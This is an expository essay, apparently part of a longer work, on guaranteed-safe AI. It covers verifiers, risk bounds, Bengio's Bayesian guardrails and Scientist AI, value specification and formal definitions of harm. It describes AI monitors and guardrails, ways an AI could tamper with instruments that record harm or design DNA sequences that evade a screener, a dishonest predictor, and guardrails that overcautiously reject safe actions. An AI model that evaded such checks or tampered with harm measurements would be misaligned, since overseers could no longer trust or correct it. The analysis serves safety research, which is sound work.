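Level 8 supplies the missing information, a formula for how much the verifier has left unchecked at any given time. Suppose the verifier has checked all but one in ten thousand of the orders that a DNA screener could receive, and has found no dangerous approval. An order picked at random would then have at most a one in ten thousand chance of being unchecked, but a terrorist would deliberately look for sequences that the verifier had not checked.

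Level 9 requires the verifier to give a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, meaning that the true probability, relative to the world model, is never higher than the bound. Outright proof is the special case where the bound is zero. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check themselves, though Dalrymple and colleagues consider Level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, since a small program can check them.

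"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8, 9 or 10. Only these levels produce, with a finite amount of work, a number that anyone can compare with a permitted risk. Yet the paper's definition of guaranteed-safe AI also includes guarantees that hold only in the limit, as at Levels 6 and 7. A system could therefore be called guaranteed safe without having what the paper calls a strong guarantee, and a buyer or regulator would have to ask which level the verifier had reached.

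### How much risk, and who decides

The permitted risk is supposed to come from a societal risk curve, which sets the highest acceptable yearly frequency for accidents of each size. In Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants, that frequency falls by a factor of 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths. A single plant may have an accident that kills ten or more people at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills a hundred or more at most once in ten million years.

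Such curves work for chemical plants because engineers have long experience with smaller accidents. Extending the Dutch rule to the death of all eight billion people would give a limit of less than two chances in 10²³ per year. No verifier could support that figure, because the chance of a mistake in the world model is far larger. So society would need another way to set a limit for the catastrophes that most worry advocates of guaranteed-safe AI.

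It would also have to divide the limit among all the screeners. If a thousand screeners each have a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident per year, there will be about one accident a year on average.

Dalrymple and colleagues leave open who would take part in the collective deliberation they hope for. A national regulator could set the risk limit, as regulators do for chemical plants, but a catastrophe could kill people in countries that had no say in setting that limit.

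### When the model may be wrong

Every one of these figures is relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for what happens when the model itself is doubtful. Suppose developers have proved that a policy is safe for n steps according to the model, and have reason to believe that the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy will then be safe in the real world with probability at least

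(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With a million steps, this comes to about 37 per cent if ε is one in a million, and about 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a billion. A system that makes one decision a second takes a million steps in less than twelve days.

The result is only a floor, because a model can be wrong about something that does no damage. A policy with a floor of 37 per cent may therefore be much safer than that. But the formula holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right up to then. Suppose instead that the model is certain to fail exactly once in the million steps, and the failure is equally likely to be at any step. Each step considered separately still has only a one-in-a-million chance of error, but the model is sure to fail and the floor falls to zero. With an ε of one in a billion, it makes almost no difference which of these two chances ε limits,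 and the floor stays at 99.9 per cent.

The formula does not show how to obtain ε. Developers could estimate it from the model's record, but to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, they would have to watch the model make about three billion correct predictions in a row. At one a second, that takes 95 years. A thousand copies running side by side could do it in five weeks, but the record would apply only as long as conditions stayed the same, which is the weakness that Dalrymple and colleagues find in testing. Physical theory is a better source for some parts of the model. It can justify a very small ε for a processor or a sensor, but hardly for how customers or financial markets will react. For those, developers would have to rely on expert judgement, and no expert has a track record of estimating probabilities as small as one in a billion.

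It helps to keep n small. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the model is inaccurate, and switching to a simpler backup when they appear. This works for errors that can be detected before they do harm.

### Averages and worst cases

A verifier can work with several models at once instead of guessing an error rate for one. If people can say how probable each model is, the uncertainty is Bayesian, and the verifier can take a weighted average across the models. If they cannot, the uncertainty is Knightian, and the verifier has to use the worst case in the set.

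In the earlier example of the disputed DNA orders, the screener's yearly risk was at most 0.0001 if the optimistic virologists were right and at most 0.01 if the pessimists were, and the permitted limit was 0.001. If the verifier gives the optimists a 95 per cent chance of being right, the average of the two bounds is about 0.0006 and the screener passes. At 90 per cent, the average is just over the limit and the screener fails. A decision based on the average therefore depends on a few points of confidence that neither camp could justify to the other, while the worst case is 0.01 however likely each camp is to be right.

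Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both kinds of uncertainty. Nobody can model human behaviour both accurately and intelligibly, so they suggest listing the things a person might do and requiring the verifier to check the specification against every one. But if the list includes everything a customer is physically able to do, hardly any useful product will pass, because somebody could always misuse it. If the developers leave out whatever seems far-fetched, their judgment of what is far-fetched becomes part of the trusted base.

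### A bound from many theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed attempt at a compromise between averaging and the worst case. Bengio and his colleagues wanted a guardrail that estimates an upper limit on the probability that an AI's proposed action causes harm, and rejects the action if the limit is too high. They introduce the idea by imagining a committee of wise people who hold different theories about the world. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote is dangerous when the member with the right theory is outvoted. If the committee instead adopts its most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk, the true risk cannot be higher. But some theories are much less plausible than others, so the guardrail should use only those that fit the evidence reasonably well.

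The guardrail uses Bayes' rule to measure how plausible each theory is. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which the guardrail raises or lowers as data arrive, according to how well the theory predicted the data. The result is the theory's posterior probability.

Bengio and colleagues prove one bound for data whose items are independent and all come from the same source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts for the proposed action, and picks the theory with the highest product. After enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the one this theory predicts, because the true theory becomes the most probable and another theory can have a higher product only by predicting more harm. But they prove only that some amount of data is enough, not how much, so nobody can know when the protection has begun. Levels 6 and 7 on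 the verifier scale have the same defect.

An agent that acts on the world changes the data it sees, so the second bound does without independence. It relies on the fact that evidence seldom discredits the truth very badly. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below a hundredth of its prior, for example, is at most one in a hundred. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

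true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm predicted by any theory kept,

for every action and at every time.

An invented case with four theories, each with a prior of one quarter, shows the trade-off:

| Theory | Posterior after some data | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The posterior-weighted average prediction is about 0.03. With α at 0.05, the guardrail keeps theories A, B and C and reports a limit of 0.2, but this α supports only about 80 per cent confidence. For 99 per cent confidence, α has to be below 0.0025. The guardrail then also keeps theory D, which raises the limit to 0.9 even though the data have made D very unlikely. Greater confidence requires keeping less likely theories, and with millions of theories instead of four, α would have to be smaller still.

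The theorem requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero, and whoever chooses α needs some idea of how large that prior is. These conditions are hard to meet because a full theory of the world would be enormous, and Bengio and colleagues hope that later bounds can work with partial explanations. They also assume that somebody has specified harm, possibly in ordinary language, and that the guardrail can calculate the posteriors, which is usually impossible to do exactly. Neural networks could approximate the posteriors, but the agent proposing the actions might then learn to find the networks' mistakes. Correcting for such errors is one of the paper's open problems.

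The bound deals well with the old worry that an AI could tamper with the instruments that record harm. The theory that a variable stands for harm and the theory that it stands for recorded harm make the same predictions until the first tampering, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them. If α is small enough, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories under consideration. It can then block the first tampering, provided that tampering is harmful under the true theory.

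### The cost in rejected actions

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a small game in which profit conflicts with safety. In each round, an agent chooses one of ten options and receives a reward. The rewards depend on a hidden string of ten binary digits, one of 1,024 possible strings. If a reward exceeds a limit, the game explodes and ends; otherwise it lasts for up to 25 rounds. They ran 10,000 games with each guardrail.

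With α close to zero, the guardrail based on the second bound rejected almost every option, so there were few explosions and very little reward, even when the permitted risk was fairly high. With α close to one, it rarely rejected anything, the game exploded often, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of options that had a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The first bound, which relies on assumptions that don't hold in the game, was about as overcautious as the second with a very small α.

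For comparison, the experiment included a guardrail that "cheats" by using the true risk of every option. It prevented almost all explosions when the permitted risk per action was low enough, but not when it was one in ten. At that risk, a run of 25 actions would end in an explosion 93 per cent of the time. A limit on each action can still allow a high total risk over many actions, even when every risk is known exactly.

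The game favours the guardrails because it is tiny and its true theory is certain to be on the list. Its results are therefore a poor basis for estimating how many safe actions a guardrail would reject in a hospital or a software company. The paper leaves open whether anyone can limit this overcaution, but suggests that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, when the danger lies in what a program does, no algorithm can block every dangerous program and allow every safe one. A guardrail that has to judge arbitrary programs and block every dangerous one must therefore sometimes block a harmless one. This result is much weaker than the title suggests. It does not show how many harmless programs a guardrail has to block, and an AI can be required to write its programs in a form that is easy to check.

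### Scientist AI

Bengio has since built a research programme on the idea. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with $30 million according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* or $40 million according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Its main project is Scientist AI, a system that predicts without having goals. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that the system would estimate the likelihood that another AI's actions cause harm and block those that are too risky, and that the first versions would build on open-source models. Bengio said at the time that such a guardrail had to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Goldman's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (2026) reported that by January 2026 his research had made him more optimistic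 "by a big margin".

In July, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) made the mathematical case for that optimism. It addresses the possibility that the predictor itself is dishonest, which the 2024 paper left aside. The new paper's predictor learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior over true-or-false statements. Its training data separate "someone claimed x" from "x", so it can treat what people say as evidence to explain rather than as an example to copy. The training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. In use, a guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with staying silent.

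The 2024 bound limits the harm from an action, while the 2026 theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. For a seriously harmful action to pass the guardrail, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are extremely rare among those training could produce, and that nothing in training favours them. The theorem takes both claims as premises. The first is plausible if harm really does require many coordinated errors. The second is harder to be sure of, since a training process can favour something its designers never meant to reward.

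The new guardrail also loses some of the earlier caution. It uses an estimate of the posterior, which averages over theories, so it resembles the averaging guardrail in the game more than the one that uses the most pessimistic credible theory. Its safety depends on the data. If the data contain no evidence of a particular hazard, an honest predictor will approve the action that sets it off. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes of this kind and deliberate misuse from their theorem.

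LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". It adds that the argument does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor, although LawZero is working on those. The paper sets requirements for separating claims from facts but offers no finished algorithm, and it leaves several of its premises to be tested by experiment. In 2026, the Scientist AI project had a theory of why a predictor could be safe but had not published any measurements of a predictor's safety.

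### Small errors over many rewrites

The older programme also had to deal with small risks that add up. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ applies here too, with n as the number of times an AI rewrites itself. To keep the total risk below one per cent, the chance of failure per rewrite must be less than one in a hundred million for a million rewrites, and less than one in a hundred billion for a billion. Careful judgement is not nearly that reliable, which is why MIRI's researchers looked to proof.

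Proving that each rewrite of an AI's code is safe removes the errors that accumulate over many rewrites, but not those that all the rewrites share. If there is a one per cent chance that an axiom behind every proof is false, that chance is still one per cent after a million rewrites. A fresh one per cent risk at each rewrite would make failure almost certain within a few hundred. The same distinction matters for guaranteed-safe AI. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ gives the chance of getting through n steps without failure when each step carries an independent risk ε. It suits a world model that goes wrong at random, but is much too pessimistic for one with a single mistaken law of biology.

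MIRI never worked out how its agents should handle probability. In a 2013 draft on "tiling" agents, which build successors on the same pattern as themselves, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff mainly considered worlds where each action has a definite result. They called their extension to probabilistic worlds very crude, and left open what rule a self-modifying agent should follow when it can only estimate the results of its choices. MIRI thus required a tiny failure rate per rewrite but had no method for calculating it.

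A provably friendly AI also had to tolerate less error than a guaranteed-safe one. If an AI damages its own goals while rewriting itself, all its successors inherit the damage and have no reason to repair it. If a gatekeeper's world model is wrong about one DNA order, the gatekeeper may still judge the next order correctly, and people can fix the model in the meantime. That advantage disappears if the one mistake causes a pandemic.

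A bound relative to a model is weaker than what the older programme wanted because it covers less. It limits the risk of certain harms over a certain period to a permitted level, whereas the older proof was meant to hold for every successor without a time limit. The older proof would also have been conditional, since it too would have relied on a trusted base, and outsiders would have found that base harder to inspect. The bound can also seem more precise than it is, a problem the older programme mostly avoided because it offered no numbers. A figure such as 99.9 per cent looks like a measurement even when the ε behind it is a guess, and nobody has yet shown how to get a better estimate for systems that deal with people rather than processors.

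## Is ruling out harm easier than specifying human values?

A verifier can limit harm only after somebody has written down what counts as harm. Researchers in the older Friendly AI programme aimed for value loading, the larger task of giving an AI everything people value as its goal. Whether ruling out harm is easier depends on how much of the world the AI can affect. It sounds much easier because people who disagree about how to live still mostly agree that nobody should release a pathogen.

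Yudkowsky wanted to give an AI the whole of human value because he expected it to sacrifice any part its makers left out. In his 2004 essay, he represented the hundreds of drives in human psychology as a sum of terms, U₁ + U₂ + … + U₂₄₅, though he added that human minds don't really run on such formulas. Suppose programmers try to give an AI something like the Ten Commandments and manage to copy the first ten terms. The AI will then act with no regard for the other 235, and might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty.

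An AI whose goal contains only safety would not leave liberty unaffected. In a hypothetical case, the AI has 100 units of effort to divide between keeping people safe and keeping them free, and each unit spent on safety does a little less good than the one before. Someone who valued both would at some point switch to freedom. The AI would spend all 100 units on safety, because even the last one makes people slightly safer.

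*Complexity of value*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, distinguishes two claims behind this argument. Complexity of value means that no short set of rules can describe what people care about. Fragility of value means that losing even a small part of the description could lead to a future that most people would find unacceptable. Similarly, dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's telephone number correctly does not connect you to someone 90 per cent like your friend. For example, in a future that preserved every human value except novelty, people might relive a single perfect experience for ever.

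The main evidence that human values are complex is that attempts to list them get long. The philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake begins with life, consciousness and activity, and has more than 25 items. A longer article, also called *Complexity of value*, argues that nobody could encode his list in one page of code, though it concedes that a definite answer would require a theory of what makes things good. Fragility is the more doubtful claim. The telephone comparison is circular, because telephone numbers are designed so that every digit matters. The budget example supports fragility, but only for an AI that pursues its goal as far as it can.

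### Coherent extrapolated volition

If nobody can write out the full list of human values, an AI might be able to infer them from people. Yudkowsky's proposal for doing this, coherent extrapolated volition, starts from a simple case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision, but Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, which is box B.

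The AI would extend this to everybody alive, predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. A strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, so agreement is not simply a majority vote. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives an example. Nearly everyone might want the AI to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, but they might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should stop the machine and leave the toppings alone.

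The programmers would get no larger vote than anyone else. They would need to specify only a procedure sound enough to find out what people would want, rather than describe a good world themselves. If people would, on extrapolation, reject the whole scheme, the AI would replace itself or shut down. If a young AI found people's extrapolated wishes too chaotic to predict, it would stop and call a programmer instead of guessing.

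Yudkowsky's essay already contains a version of the idea that ruling things out is easier. He wrote that preventing a narrow range of futures should take less agreement than steering humanity into one. In his example, there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant and much wiser descendants will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. But before publishing the essay, he had decided that such rules might not belong in the first design, because they could make the programmers' starting point too hard to replace.

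The later article on Arbital calls coherent extrapolated volition far too difficult for a first attempt at machine intelligence. The AI would have an open-ended mission with nobody directing it, and even the phrase "know more" needs interpretation. The article recommends starting with an AI that performs limited tasks. On this point, the people who hoped for value loading had moved towards the guaranteed-safe programme's starting position.

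### From no specification to all of human value

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The examples in the table are invented and are about a robot that helps people in their homes.

| Level | Kind of specification | Example for a home-help robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The makers train the robot and write no rules |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition | A panel watches the robot at work |
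| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | "Don't hurt anyone" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to express | The arm never presses on a person with more than a set force |
| 4 | Formal rules that rely on neural networks to recognise human concepts | The robot never lifts a person who is in pain, and a network judges who is in pain |
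| 5 | Formal rules that an AI composes and people audit part by part | Several hundred rules about medicines, stairs and hot drinks |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A definition of harm that covers injury, neglect and humiliation |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | All that the occupant values, including what has nothing to do with housework |

Level 7 amounts to value loading, but none of the paper's eight worked examples, which range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate, requires a specification that complete.

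The difficulty rises unevenly along the scale. Engineers routinely write Level 3 rules, such as rules that keep a drone inside a safe region. From Level 4 upwards, somebody has to connect formal logic to ideas such as pain. A neural network can learn the connection from examples, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most data on human choices fit more than one account of what people want, and that even an infinite amount would not settle which is right. For example, a person who always takes the stairs may enjoy the exercise or be afraid of lifts. At Level 5, people also have to trust their own audit of rules that an AI wrote.

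One approach in the paper comes close to the older aim. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an AI are players in a game who share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The AI can do well only by learning from the person, so it has a reason to accept correction. A natural specification is that the AI be provably beneficial to that person. Like coherent extrapolated volition, the approach replaces a written list of values with a procedure for finding them, and it depends on a correct account of how people's behaviour reveals what they want.

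### Specifications that can be satisfied

Dalrymple and colleagues exclude one kind of specification, an unbounded evaluation of the state of the world. More is always better under a goal such as "as much reward as possible", which is the goal of Yudkowsky's machine that fills the solar system with records of reward. They argue that a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely, because that relieves the pressure to optimise. In the budget example, liberty was sacrificed because the goal demanded as much safety as possible. A rule that safety must reach the level that 60 units can buy would leave 40 units for other things.

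A bound on the score does not by itself remove an AI's incentive to keep raising it. The score x/(1 + x) never exceeds 1, but it always rises as x grows. An AI that maximises it scores 0.99 when x is 99 and can still score higher by increasing x. To remove the incentive, the maximum score must be attainable, or the system must treat some lower score as good enough. Guaranteed-safe AI can do the latter through its permitted level of risk. A policy passes if its risk is within the limit, and reducing the risk further does not improve the result.

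An AI trying to sell as much as possible within a limit on harm still has reason to cause harms the limit doesn't count, if they increase sales. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once somebody aims at it. Suppose a DNA screener rejects any sequence that closely resembles a known pathogen. Resemblance is a good sign of danger among ordinary orders. But an AI that designs sequences to do a biological job and pass the screen will search among those that don't resemble any listed pathogen, and some of those may be dangerous too. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system it governs is good at planning. An incomplete list of harms can therefore fail in much the same way as an incomplete list of values.

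Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI describe two ways to make do with a less accurate specification. One is to write a conservative specification, which demands more than safety requires, for example that the AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. This avoids the need to define harm, but rules out most of what a home-help robot is for. The other is to write the specification for a whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can give a formula for correctly recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, but engineers can write one for not hitting anything, which is what people care about.

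### A formal definition of harm

General-purpose systems make both methods difficult. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on a great many facts about the person who follows it. The developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore include a general definition of harm in an appendix. They take it from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, worked on both papers.

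The definition uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on others. Changing one variable and recalculating everything that follows from it shows what would have happened otherwise. Each outcome o has a utility u(o) between 0 and 1, which measures how good it is for the person concerned. The model also contains a default utility d, the level that is normal or expected in the situation. An event that leads to outcome o harms the person if

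u(o) < d, and some alternative to the event would have led to an outcome o′ with u(o′) > u(o).

Beckers and colleagues describe a system that reads brain scans more accurately than human doctors do but misses one patient's operable tumour. In a milder version with invented numbers, the patient survives in poor health, an outcome worth 0.5, when immediate surgery would have led to one worth 0.9. The family sets the default at 0.8, which they think a patient with an operable tumour can normally expect. By that default, the system harmed the patient, since 0.5 is below 0.8 and a better outcome was available. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, that any policy misses some tumours, and that the fair default for a missed tumour is 0.4. By the hospital's default, the same error did not harm the patient, because 0.5 is above 0.4.

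The size of the harm changes as well. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure it as

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)).

With the family's default, the harm is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. With the hospital's, the difference is 0.4 − 0.5, which is negative, so the harm is zero. The family and the hospital agree about every fact in the case, including what surgery would have achieved, and disagree only about the default, d.

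Beckers and colleagues consider this a strength of the definition. People who argue over whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life may likewise be arguing about the right default. They are right that knowing this helps in analysing a dispute, but a verifier needs one value of d before it can start. The definition makes the value judgement visible as a single number, but provides no way to choose that number.

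A fixed default can also give a strange result even when everyone agrees on the default. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, discuss a case in which Alice robs Bob of an amount K. Bob's utility is 1 afterwards and would have been 1 + K in the relevant counterfactual. With a default of 1, the formula gives zero harm however much Alice took. For it to give a harm of K, the default would have to be at least 1 + K, so it would depend on the size of the theft. A specification with this fault would let an AI take any amount from people whose utility stayed at or above the default.

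### Compared with doing nothing

Richens, Beard and Thompson use a default action instead of a default utility, and ask how much worse off a person is than if the agent had taken that action. Ammann suggests something similar in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of the ARIA programme's thesis, giving the example of a specification that caps the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This suits a gatekeeper, a system that must approve an AI's outputs before they take effect, because nothing happens when it blocks an output. If it blocks an output meant for a DNA synthesiser, for example, the synthesiser makes no DNA and therefore no pathogen.

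How much harm a treatment does depends on what it is compared with, even in simple medical cases. Beckers and colleagues use an example from Richens, Beard and Thompson in which half the patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20. Either way, 80 per cent survive. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms 10 per cent, the patients it kills who would have recovered without it. Beckers and colleagues instead compare all the options together and find that Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent, because 20 per cent of patients die under it and Treatment 2 would have saved 80 per cent of those. On this comparison, Treatment 2 harms the 20 per cent of patients it kills.

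Both methods explain why doctors prefer Treatment 1. But if harm is measured against no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody does no harm, even though 30 more patients in every hundred die than under either treatment. An AI that met this kind of specification could let people die when it could easily have saved them. The definition based on a default utility can count omissions as harm, because Halpern's account of causation allows a failure to act as a cause. For example, someone who promised to water a neighbour's plants and didn't may have caused the plants to die.

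Doing nothing is also hard to define for a system that is already running. For a power-grid controller, it could mean holding the last settings, handing over to a human or switching off, and any of these could cause a blackout. If the system has the kind of backup that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, its actions are compared with what the backup would do, so the engineers who design the backup set the standard for harm. That standard may shift over time. Once a hospital depends on an AI and has dismissed its specialists, switching the AI off injures patients who would have been fine before the hospital installed it.

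### How much of human value comes back

These difficulties support a serious objection to the newer programme, which is that a general definition of harm needs a utility for every outcome an AI might bring about, and such a utility function is most of what value loading was supposed to provide. In the case of Yudkowsky's overprotective AI, a specification that doesn't count lost liberty as harm permits the AI to take liberty away, but one that does count it requires somebody to decide how much liberty is worth how much safety. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point, and say that covering the relevant utilities and downstream effects in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

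The definition saves some of the work. Because the formula caps the better alternative at the default, nobody needs to rank outcomes above that level. A specification of harm can leave open whether a future rich in art is better than one rich in sport, as long as both are at least as good as the default. Many disagreements about how to live are of this kind, and coherent extrapolated volition would also have left many of them open. The definition doesn't save this work below the default, where pain, poverty, humiliation and loneliness all count. The list of ways a life can go badly is probably about as long as Frankena's list of intrinsic goods.

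An omission is also less dangerous in a specification than in a goal. An AI whose goal leaves out liberty will sacrifice liberty for whatever the goal includes. If a gatekeeper's specification leaves it out, the gatekeeper only fails to stop AIs that attack liberty, and many AIs have neither a reason nor the means to do so. For example, a DNA screener's specification can leave out liberty because the screener only accepts or refuses orders, which has little effect on anyone's liberty.

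The main reply to the objection is that ruling out harm is easier than specifying human values, and it is a good reply for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish task-specific services, which often allow a local definition of safety, from general assistants, which may need a broad notion of harm. Some local definitions are short, such as that a chip should stop working outside a given area or after a given date. For an AI that translates a program from one language to another, the specification is that the new program must do the same thing as the old one and have none of the security flaws on a list. Writing this specification doesn't require a theory of the good life, though someone still has to choose which flaws to list.

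Self-driving cars need a fuller specification, and the paper suggests a "rulebook", a set of rules in order of priority, so that avoiding a collision with a person might come before staying in lane. The order expresses a value judgement that traffic law has already largely made. Beckers and colleagues describe a case that the law has not settled. A car detects a stationary vehicle ahead and steers into the safety fence, which injures its passenger, Bob. Hitting the vehicle would have been much worse. Bob says that he could have swerved round it if the car had alerted him, but the car allows drivers ten seconds to react and would have hit the vehicle in eight. Whether the car harmed Bob depends on whether he would have got round in time, and on what a passenger in that kind of emergency is entitled to expect.

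For other tasks in the same literature, the narrow route still requires specifying human values. The paper's medical system is supposed to recommend effective treatments, but some patients would accept a shorter life for a more comfortable one, and some would not. Its climate system must find interventions that keep both the climate and the ecosystem healthy, and these would almost certainly help some regions and harm others. Ammann lists healthcare triage as a possible application for ARIA's tools. Triage means deciding whom to treat first, so its specification has to define whose needs matter more. The purpose of these tasks is to weigh people's interests, and limiting side effects can't replace deciding how to weigh them.

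A narrow specification works best where the AI can affect only a few things, people already agree on what would damage them, and refusing to act is safe. Cryptographic software and DNA synthesis largely fit that description, but a general assistant does not. Even a good narrow specification can lose its meaning if the world model used to define it changes.

### Who chooses the specification?

Ammann expects the choice of specification to matter more as proofs become easier to produce. Once machines can write and check proofs, people mainly have to trust the specification and the assumptions around it. Her thesis proposes tools that would help people state their requirements and would check draft specifications for edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also proposes research on how groups should deliberate about acceptable risks, and on bargaining methods for combining their preferences when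 information about those preferences is incomplete.

Ammann writes that if this work succeeds, specifications will reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This is very similar to coherent extrapolated volition, but Yudkowsky's AI would predict what people would conclude if they were wiser, while Ammann wants real people to deliberate and agree. They can object if their views are summarized wrongly. Yudkowsky thought that a person acting on a friend's behalf should not extrapolate the friend's wishes further than the friend would readily accept, because people are too inclined to meddle in the lives of others for the others' own good. He made an exception for a superintelligence that could read minds. ARIA's method stays within the limit he set for humans, so it also preserves any ignorance and prejudice that remain after deliberation.

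Even if people agreed on what counts as harm to one person, they would still have to decide what makes a specification fair. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The first policy harms people at random, while the second harms only members of one poor minority. A specification that limits only total harm would treat the two policies as equal, though most people would not.

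The result of bargaining also depends on the default, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to a bargaining scheme in which a randomly chosen person decides everything if there is no agreement. Suppose that 99 per cent of people would choose a future worth 1 to everyone, and that 1 per cent would choose a terrible future worth −100 to the majority. Without an agreement, the majority's expected value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100), or −0.01. They would do better to accept a future worth 0 to them, so the cruel minority can demand everything in return for doing no harm.

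A guaranteed-safe system has a more natural starting point, in which nobody deploys it until the parties agree. The cruel minority can then threaten only delay. But this gives every objector a veto, and delay harms people who are badly off without the system, such as patients waiting for a drug it might help find.

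## Does a proof about a model tell us anything about the world?

Even if everyone agreed on a safety specification, a verifier could check it only against a world model. The resulting proof would be about the model, while the harm it is meant to prevent happens in the world. Critics have made this objection to both programmes. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who doubted that provably safe AI was feasible, raised it against the older one, provably Friendly AI. He argued that any proof about an AI's effects has to assume some theory of physics, and if physicists later revise the theory, the proof may no longer hold.

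Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics is unfinished, but they think the best current theories are completely accurate within certain limits. Quantum gravity, for instance, seems to make no difference to today's AI systems. Designers can therefore prove that a system is safe according to those theories, and require in the specification that nothing takes the system outside the limits. In an online discussion Omohundro, following the physicist Sean Carroll, said the theories hold at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts, away from black holes and the early universe. Chemical bonds are well within that limit, since each involves fewer than ten electronvolts.

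This is a good answer to Goertzel. When Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity, bridges designed with Newton's theory stayed up, because the two theories give almost exactly the same results for bridges. (A revision can also change the concepts used to state a goal, but that is a separate difficulty.) Another participant in the discussion pointed out a more serious problem, which is that nobody can calculate from fundamental physics how most everyday materials will behave. Engineers use a different approximation for each kind of system, and many of these come from measurements. A proof about a real machine depends on those approximations, and hardly anyone has proved that they follow from the fundamental laws.

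### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

- At Level 0 there is no world model. The developers' assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data and the program.
- At Level 1 the model is a simulator that a machine has learned and nobody can interpret.
- At Level 2 a machine learns to generate models of cause and effect. People can test it by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists already trust.
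- At Level 3 human experts have audited the whole causal model, though a machine may have helped to write it.
- At Level 4 somebody has formally verified that the model is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics.
- At Level 5 there is again no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

A designer can mix levels in one system, using rigorous models of the sensors and weaker models of society, such as sets of possible behaviours that represent people. Dalrymple and colleagues remark that a readable and very accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

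"Sound abstraction" at Level 4 has an exact meaning. Let X be the set of detailed physical states and f the law that takes each state to the probabilities of the next. Let A be a smaller set of coarse states and g the coarse model's rule for what follows each of them. The relation a links each detailed state to the coarse states that describe it. The abstraction is sound if

f ; a ⪯ a ; g,

where the semicolon means "followed by". One can apply the physical law and then describe the result coarsely, or describe the present state coarsely and then apply the coarse rule. The second route has to allow for everything the first can produce. It may allow for more.

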